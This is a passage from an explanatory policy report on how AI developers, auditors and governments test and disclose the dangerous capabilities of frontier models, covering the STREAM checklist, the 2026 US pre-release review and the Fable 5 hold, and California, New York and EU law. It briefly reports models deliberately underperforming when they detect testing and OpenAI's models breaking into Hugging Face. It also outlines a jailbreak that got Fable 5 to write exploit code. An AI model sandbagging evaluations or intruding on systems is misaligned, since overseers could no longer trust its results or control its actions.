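*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) turns similar requirements into a checklist for developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point for each of the 28 criteria it meets in full and half a point for each it meets in part. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can still get credit by showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about it. A developer could do the same for details it leaves out of an announcement.

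Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model with the checklist. The report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory procedures and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks.

The report also gave results for a test of practical virology, on which o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used an easy format, in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder one, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, which had slightly different questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and it could not have followed a recommendation that the test's creators had not yet published. But it should have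 warned readers that an easy format can hide a real difference, since they would naturally conclude from the equal scores that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

Reed and colleagues also examined reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a result that would have changed the company's conclusion. The Opus 4 report gave a score on a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. For a model that gets about half the questions right, a test that short has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

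STREAM grades the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well. McCaslin and colleagues expected the checklist to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. That version would need to put more weight on budget and human help, because an exploit that cost $2,000 differs greatly in practical importance from one that cost $2 million.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can stop publication?

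A good report can still mislead if the developer chooses which reports get published. In the earlier worked example, a positive outside test raised a reader's estimate that the leap was real from 0.49 to 0.89, because a positive result was eight times as likely if the leap was real as if it was not (for example, 80% against 10%).

Suppose the developer quietly commissions three such tests and publishes only a positive one. If the tests make their errors independently, the chance of at least one positive result is about 99% with a leap and 27% without. The factor of eight falls to about 3.7, and the reader's estimate should rise only to 0.78. A reader who doesn't know about the unpublished tests will be too confident, even though each evaluator did honest work. A developer's power to veto publication can therefore mislead readers as much as its power to choose a friendly evaluator.

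Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors in a draft audit and have its objections recorded. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration, but outsiders would always get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

The paper recommends that an auditor's fee not depend on the findings and that no auditor rely heavily on one client. It cites the failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It acknowledges that these rules are not enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

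Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With less than three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. They can rarely rule out a striking ability in a week, though they may have time to confirm one.

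Partners with early access are not independent evaluators in this sense. Anthropic chose the companies that tried Mythos Preview in April. They received free credits and got the model before others did, and that early access gave them a reason to approve of the restrictions. They were still the best judges of some questions. Mozilla, for example, knows better than any hired evaluator whether a bug in Firefox is real and worth fixing. Access also did not always lead to praise, since XBOW preferred GPT-5.5.

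"External testing" in a system card can also cover quite different work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the developers that belong to this industry body. It distinguishes checking a developer's results, testing its claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff that it lacks. A biologist hired to write test questions is supplying expertise and may never see the results, let alone verify them.

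*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, said the public should know how much time and access outside evaluators had, whether the developer paid them and what they could not disclose. It also argued that third parties offer advantages a company's own staff and contractors can't match, because thousands of people are willing to test AI models, they come from more varied backgrounds and they have no commercial ties to the developer.

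AI companies' terms of service often forbid independent testing of their models. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise that companies would not ban or sue people who test models in good faith. This would help with public models but much less with a withheld one, which outsiders can test only if the developer gives them access. Disclosing the terms of access matters even more for a withheld model, because nobody else can repeat the test.

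### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to be cautious about outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing, and that repeating them exactly may require trade secrets or systems that the company can't share safely. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with grey-box access can work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities it produces. A leaked record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would help criminals, and evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Longer tests also occupy staff and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

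Other industries have dealt with similar problems. In company mergers, for example, "clean teams" examine a rival's secrets but take no part in commercial decisions. An AI developer can keep the model on its own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, record what they do and make them read sensitive documents on site. Secure hardware could protect both the evaluator's questions and the developer's model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but as of January 2026 only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

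These measures suit trade secrets better than unpatched exploits, because a leaked exploit may harm the company's customers and many other people, while a company whose model size leaks loses some of its advantage. An evaluator can often avoid needing the company's list of unpatched flaws by testing the model on flaws that are already public, as ExploitBench and ExploitGym did.

A non-disclosure agreement that stops an evaluator from leaking an exploit may also stop the evaluator from reporting that the model performed badly. A fair agreement would list the technical details that must stay secret and let the evaluator publish the overall result.

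### How much outside testing did companies allow?

Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators that year had no more access than ordinary users. A few organisations and government institutes received early or deeper access. Companies sometimes did not name the evaluators in their system cards, and the tests were usually one-off and done under confidential contracts. In more promising examples, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

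*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards. Seven companies scored zero for involving even an internal audit team. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may test more or less than it promises.

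The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On risk assessment, which covers internal and external testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each received an F.

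OpenAI came first in this category, partly because it worked with a wider variety of outside testers. The panel credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits, but according to the index, the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so some of the low grades may reflect secrecy as well as a lack of testing, though outsiders don't benefit from undisclosed tests.

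Evaluators have begun to agree on common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. UK AISI expects the guidance to make results easier to compare.

### What an audit leaves to trust

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, not the most it could do. If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Better instructions, a larger budget or further training might raise the rate. A model may also deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

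Audit findings also go out of date. A company can change a model's instructions, give it a new tool or relax a filter within days of the auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and its certification to lapse when those conditions change.

Even when an audit is thorough and up to date, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. That is often an improvement, because the auditor has less to gain from a particular answer and has a reputation to lose. But an audit won't persuade someone who distrusts both. The Senate committee that cleared the NSA over the DES cipher was in effect an auditor, but it published only a summary, so critics who suspected the government of hiding something had little new to examine.

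An audit of the December cryptography findings would have the same limitation. Qualified auditors, such as members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, could check the mathematics, compare the two companies' discoveries and read the logs to see how much of the work the models did. They could tell the public whether the companies had described the weaknesses fairly. But they would have to leave out the name of the affected scheme, so a hospital would still not know which devices to upgrade first.

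## Does telling the government give the public grounds to judge?

A developer that keeps its evidence from the public can still show it to the government, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cryptographic findings. Officials can then act on it, for instance by telling agencies to replace a weak cryptographic scheme or delaying a model's release. The public may also be able to rely on the officials' judgement instead of the developer's, but only if people outside government have a reason to trust the officials and can check at least part of what they say. In 2026 US officials acted several times on what they learned about AI models, but published very little about their reasons.

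### The executive order of June 2026

The US arrangement rests on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It covers models with advanced hacking abilities and works as follows:

- The NSA and other agencies design classified tests and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".
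- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before a limited release, so the public may have to wait longer. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

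The order does not require officials to publish a result either. They are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, warned that developers may learn little about how officials judged their models and will struggle to contest a designation. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

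According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the White House told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The public loses little evidence through this exclusion, because outsiders can test such a model once it is released, but it is a greater loss for the government, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

The White House finished the detailed framework around the start of August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. It complained that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*,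 2026). A White House spokesperson replied that the government had no duty to broadcast material just because it was unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*).

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government argued that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

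Nobody has published a list of the companies that take part. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not name them when he discussed the programme in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Without such a list, it is hard to learn anything from a model going on sale. Suppose that a reader sees a 30% chance that a new model is too dangerous to release, and that the government objects to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

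| What the reader knows about the review | Chance that a released model is too dangerous |
|---|---|
| The government reviewed the model, and its objections always stop a release | 9% |
| The government reviewed the model, but companies ignore half of its objections | 21% |
| As in the row above, but there is only an even chance that the company submitted the model | 26% |

In the bottom row the reader has learned almost nothing, although the government's tests are just as good as in the top row.

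### The halt to public assessments

The US already had a civilian body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that tested models and published some of its findings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with all five leading US developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

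About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while agencies put the order into effect. This account comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally.

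Five months later the centre had not resumed publishing, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), dated 8 November. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hoped this would bring the centre more money and influence, while critics feared officials would alter or mute its findings.

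Because of the halt, the centre could no longer tell the public if it found that a company had exaggerated a model's abilities to impress investors or had played down a danger.

### The hold on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June Anthropic received an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

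The Commerce Department had used its power over exports, which is separate from the voluntary programme. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had given an assurance about licensing, but it covered only the part of his order on testing.

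The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had heard only a spoken account of one *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, according to the company's description quoted in Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026).

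Anthropic gave a fuller account when the hold ended. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But Anthropic named only the models, not the vulnerabilities, so outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison.

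The government may have had another worry besides the jailbreak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China.

The government ended the hold in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The letter did not cover Fable 5, as Gold noted in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also agreed to work with the government on future models and to report malicious activity.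 Lutnick kept the right to bring back licensing, according to a Reuters report summarised in LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

It is hard to tell why the government changed its mind. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin*, at the time of the first letter, that nobody had explained what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. The new filter is the obvious explanation for the change on Fable 5. Yet Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, the Commerce Department must have disagreed with its own testers, learned of their view too late, or acted for some other reason. CAISI had stopped publishing, so the public learned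 of its favourable verdict only from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

The administration is more likely to have acted out of a general worry about powerful models than to retaliate against Anthropic, though officials could have had both motives. Some readers will suspect retaliation because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. But the administration also asked OpenAI, which had no part in that dispute, to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

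### Does the government approve releases?

In July a White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases. The official told CNBC that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr. The denial may be accurate about the testing programme, but it is plainly wrong about the previous month, because Anthropic had no choice about the export order.

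The government can also influence a release without vetoing it. CNBC's sources expected the new arrangements to give the White House a decisive say over which companies get a model first. The index of withheld records suggests that the White House soon had that say, because officials were writing to AI companies to name the partners they had cleared.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The article does not identify the models or sources, or give dates or reasons. "Pulled back" could refer to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose suspension was public knowledge in June, but "rejected" suggests that there are others. If so, officials have judged some models too dangerous to release without the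 public knowing that those models exist.

### Who learned of the cryptographic weaknesses, and when?

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises reports by heise and the Financial Times, places the request before the November rumours about broken encryption. VandeHei added that Google had made similar progress "to a lesser extent" and that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

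OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their statement of 5 December, but the statement is otherwise compatible with the Axios account. The companies reported weaknesses that posed no immediate threat, and VandeHei wrote that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei did not make clear whether that power would be used to run a known attack or to have AI models search for a better one. The second would mean that nobody yet has a method that works.

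The accounts also show how unevenly the news spread.

| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and CAISI | The labs were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | From the summer, according to VandeHei |
| The public | AI companies had made discoveries that affect some encryption | 2 December |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Enough to call the discovery "new" and "valid" | By 3 December |
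| The public | The names of two companies, and that the weaknesses are mathematical | 5 December |
| The public | The affected scheme | Still unknown on 6 December |

Some companies may have known more than the public. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", as WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports. He may have meant the NSA's public advisory or a private briefing. A company with a private briefing could upgrade its most exposed systems first, while its competitors would have to guess which of their systems were most exposed.

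Companies outside the US use the same cryptography but are in a weaker position to judge. Britain's agency at least knew enough to brief reporters on 3 December, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said about 70% of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. A bank in a country that Washington did not brief had only the public statements.

The June hold had similar effects. The first institutions to regain Mythos 5 were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. That month, intelligence bodies from the US and its closest allies jointly warned that dangerous AI-driven attacks were months rather than years away. The warning did not refer to any particular AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered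 Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, so it contained no testable claim about a model.

### What the UK does differently

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers for early access, but it publishes results. Its reports on Mythos Preview were detailed enough for Ciaran Martin to criticise the tests and for readers to sort out the confusion over the model's two versions, but they contained no instructions for breaking into a real network.

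The Associated Press put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The smaller budget may explain why the US centre tests less. But the centre was publishing until officials told it to stop, so the budget doesn't explain why it now publishes nothing.

British officials aren't open about everything. The institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and Anthropic reported the combined findings of all the testers in its own words. The National Cyber Security Centre was as guarded as the NSA about the cryptographic weaknesses. It is reasonable to be more open about a score on a simulated network than about those weaknesses, because the score helps attackers very little, while the name of a weak algorithm would tell them what to attack.

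### Why tell the government in confidence?

Officials can act much faster on a private report than the public can on a published one. The Commerce Department halted Fable 5 three days after its release, and VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its December warning sooner than even the companies expected. A company can also tell officials what it could never publish, such as the method behind an attack. Under the June order, agencies were to set up a clearinghouse where they and the industry could check reported flaws and decide which to fix first.

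The government also has rare expertise. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency, and that the December cooperation looked like "smart, proactive thinking".

These are good reasons for telling officials first, but much weaker reasons for officials to say nothing afterwards. Speed also makes mistakes more likely. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, the government took a product used by hundreds of millions of people offline for over two weeks because of something many other models could do. If Anthropic was wrong, the public has been told that a real danger was trivial. Without a public record, outsiders cannot find out which happened, and officials have less reason to do better next time.

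Secrecy also invites suspicion of decisions that may have been sound. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the purpose of testing is to give people a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a hidden process can't do. Anyone who distrusts a decision can attribute an approval to favouritism or a refusal to a grudge.

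### The NSA's conflicting jobs

The NSA breaks other countries' codes and also protects American ones. A weakness that few people know about helps it with the first job but endangers the second. Many people concluded from Dual_EC, the random number generator with a probable back door, that the agency had put code-breaking first. In June 2015 the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 to stop the standards agency NIST from using its funds to consult the NSA on altering cryptographic standards, but the final bill left the ban out, Freedom Bunker reports. The amendment's sponsor, Thomas Massie, predicted on 5 December that AI would inevitably expose secret back doors, if it hadn't already.

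No public evidence connects the December weaknesses to a back door. The companies described flaws that have always been in the mathematics. But the NSA might already have known about them, as it apparently knew about differential cryptanalysis long before outsiders did. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" is only modest evidence against this, because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency.

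Because of this conflict, readers should give the agency's warning more weight than its reassurance. By urging everyone to abandon the older schemes, the NSA makes its own code-breaking harder, so it has little reason to do this unless it thinks the danger is real. Its warning therefore meets something like Spence's condition for a credible signal. Saying that there is no immediate threat does the agency no harm and might even help it, since targets who feel safe keep using weak encryption. For the same reason, the months between the first private reports and the public warning are the part of the story that most needs explaining.

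The NSA is also a prospective customer. ExecutiveGov reports that Kosiba wanted "access to all the models" and that the agency was trying to acquire the best ones faster. An agency that wants to use a model has some reason to stay on good terms with the company that makes it, and perhaps to prefer that others get it later.

### What officials could publish

The simplest remedy is an unclassified summary. Officials could publish the basic facts about a model that any good evaluation report contains and state whether the results supported the developer's public claims. The UK institute's reports show this is feasible. Homeland Security News Wire argues that officials could also safely publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. A precise threshold might tempt a developer to aim just below it, so officials would have reason to keep the test questions secret.

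Anthropic and several partners have proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which scores each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. On 12 June the Commerce Department could have published these four scores without describing the technique. Anthropic in effect replied that the first score should be close to zero, and independent experts with access to the Amazon report could have said who was right.

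Readers of a summary still have to trust the people who wrote it, as they did with the Senate's summary on the DES cipher. Classified briefings for legislators can help if the administration's opponents attend. If a member who had criticised the NSA for years was satisfied after a briefing, that would be good evidence, like Thomas Ptacek's reversal in the DNS case. But members can't repeat the details, and they may lack the expertise to notice what officials left out. They would need technical staff with security clearances.

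Delayed publication gives outsiders the most to check, if officials commit to a date. The case for keeping the June letter secret is already weak because Anthropic has described the jailbreak in outline and blocks it almost every time. The Commerce Department could now publish its reasons without any technical details that are still sensitive.

The cryptographic findings will have to stay secret until far fewer people use the affected schemes. Some other parts of the record are much less sensitive, including the dates when officials first heard of the weaknesses, the foreign governments and companies they told, and the wording of the request to pause research. The NSA could publish a salted hash of its full assessment now. When it later released the document, readers could check whether the agency had really believed in December 2026 that there was no immediate threat.

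## What does the law require when a model is withheld?

The federal testing programme is voluntary, so the binding duties on US developers come mostly from the states. Developers that supply models in Europe must also follow EU rules. All these laws tie most public disclosure to *deployment*, when a developer lets others use a model. Before then, developers report mainly to officials and in confidence.

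Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. The Trump administration has tried to override state laws by other means. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that some conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. State laws therefore remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

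### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is exempt from them, however capable its model is.

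| What triggers the duty | What the developer provides | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a large developer | A safety framework, reviewed yearly | The public | All but the redactions |
| Deploying a new or substantially modified model | A transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | All but the redactions |
| Internal use by a large developer | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
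| A critical safety incident | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised, combined information once a year from 2027 |

The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors and manages internal use. It covers all the developer's models together, so readers can't tell from it which unreleased models have crossed a threshold. The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual report will cover only incidents.

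SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. If a criminal gets a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack personally, the case doesn't clearly fit any of these. Much of the danger that Anthropic described in April 2026 may therefore fall outside the definition.

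The definition of an incident is narrow too. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company probably did not have to report the break-in to California, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban can apply to blog posts and interviews, not just formal reports, and it covers both exaggeration and false reassurance. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The definition of catastrophic risk also limits this rule, so a false claim that a model finds more bugs than existing tools would probably not break it.

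Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 18 minutes at the revenue it reported in April. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a violation, and their reports may be the most likely way for a false announcement to be exposed.

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. It does not have to send the original to the state. Readers can't check whether the developer redacted a document honestly, though an investigator could do so later.

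### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 announcements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. The final version brought the law closer to California's, for example by using revenue instead of computing power to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

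Some differences remain. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included.

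The law that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 is the first in any state to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI endorsed the law. An annual audit could still come many months after a company announces a dangerous model.

### The European Union

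The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission must publish a list of these models, so the public could at least learn that a model exists.

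Most leading Western developers have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a *model report* by the time it places a model on the market. The report describes the model's abilities and behaviour, documents the risk assessment and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

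The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary only when, and only as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive material. They report serious incidents to officials. The deadline is two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and longer for other kinds of harm.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

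The duties in the EU AI Act generally apply only once a developer places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. It therefore usually doesn't cover a model that a company in California keeps to itself.

The law is less clear if the company relies on the model for its own work. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which some readers could take to include internal use. But a recital can only help interpret a law, not create a duty by itself, so a developer would have a good argument against that reading.

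### A model for forty partners

Suppose a large Californian developer, which has signed the EU code, trains a model above both computing thresholds. Its staff start using the model on 24 February. On 7 April, it gives the model to forty companies so they can search their own software for flaws, and it announces that it will not make the model generally available.

| Step | California | European Union | What the public must be able to see |
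|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing about this model | Notice to the Commission if the developer plans to supply the model in the EU | At most, an entry on the Commission's list |
| Internal use | A confidential summary of any risk assessment | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Access for forty partners | A transparency report, if this counts as deployment | A model report, if the developer supplies the model in the EU | The Californian report with redactions, and perhaps an EU summary |
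| Refusal of general release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

California may learn about the internal use late. If the developer sent its last quarterly summary on 1 February, the next is due on 1 May, more than three weeks after the partners received the model. From 2027, New York will also require its own filings and set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Whether the public gets a report at the third step depends on why the partners receive the model. Under SB 53, giving a model to others is not deployment if they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Forty companies that search their own software with the model are using it, so the developer should publish a report. But if the contracts describe the partners as testers who send back results, the developer could argue that it has deployed nothing. The developer is the first to judge whether it has deployed the model, and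 it does not have to tell the public that it has made that judgement.

Even when a report is due, the law requires little detail. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not have to give a false-positive rate, the number of failed attempts, the cost or a comparison with other tools. A few pages might be enough. Much of the 245-page system card for Mythos Preview therefore went beyond what California required.

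The law required even less disclosure for the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December. The companies found them while testing unreleased models, so neither had to publish a transparency report for those models. Finding a mathematical weakness is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. If either company assessed the discovery as a catastrophic risk from internal use, it would have to send California a summary, but the public would not see it. None of these laws appears to have required the companies to tell the public anything on 5 December. They could still face penalties under SB 53 for a misleading statement, but only if it concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

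### What investors are owed

US securities law covers some capability claims that AI laws don't. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, forbids false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids statements that mislead by leaving out an important fact. The rule applies to listed companies and to private companies that sell shares to investors. Whoever brings the case has to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

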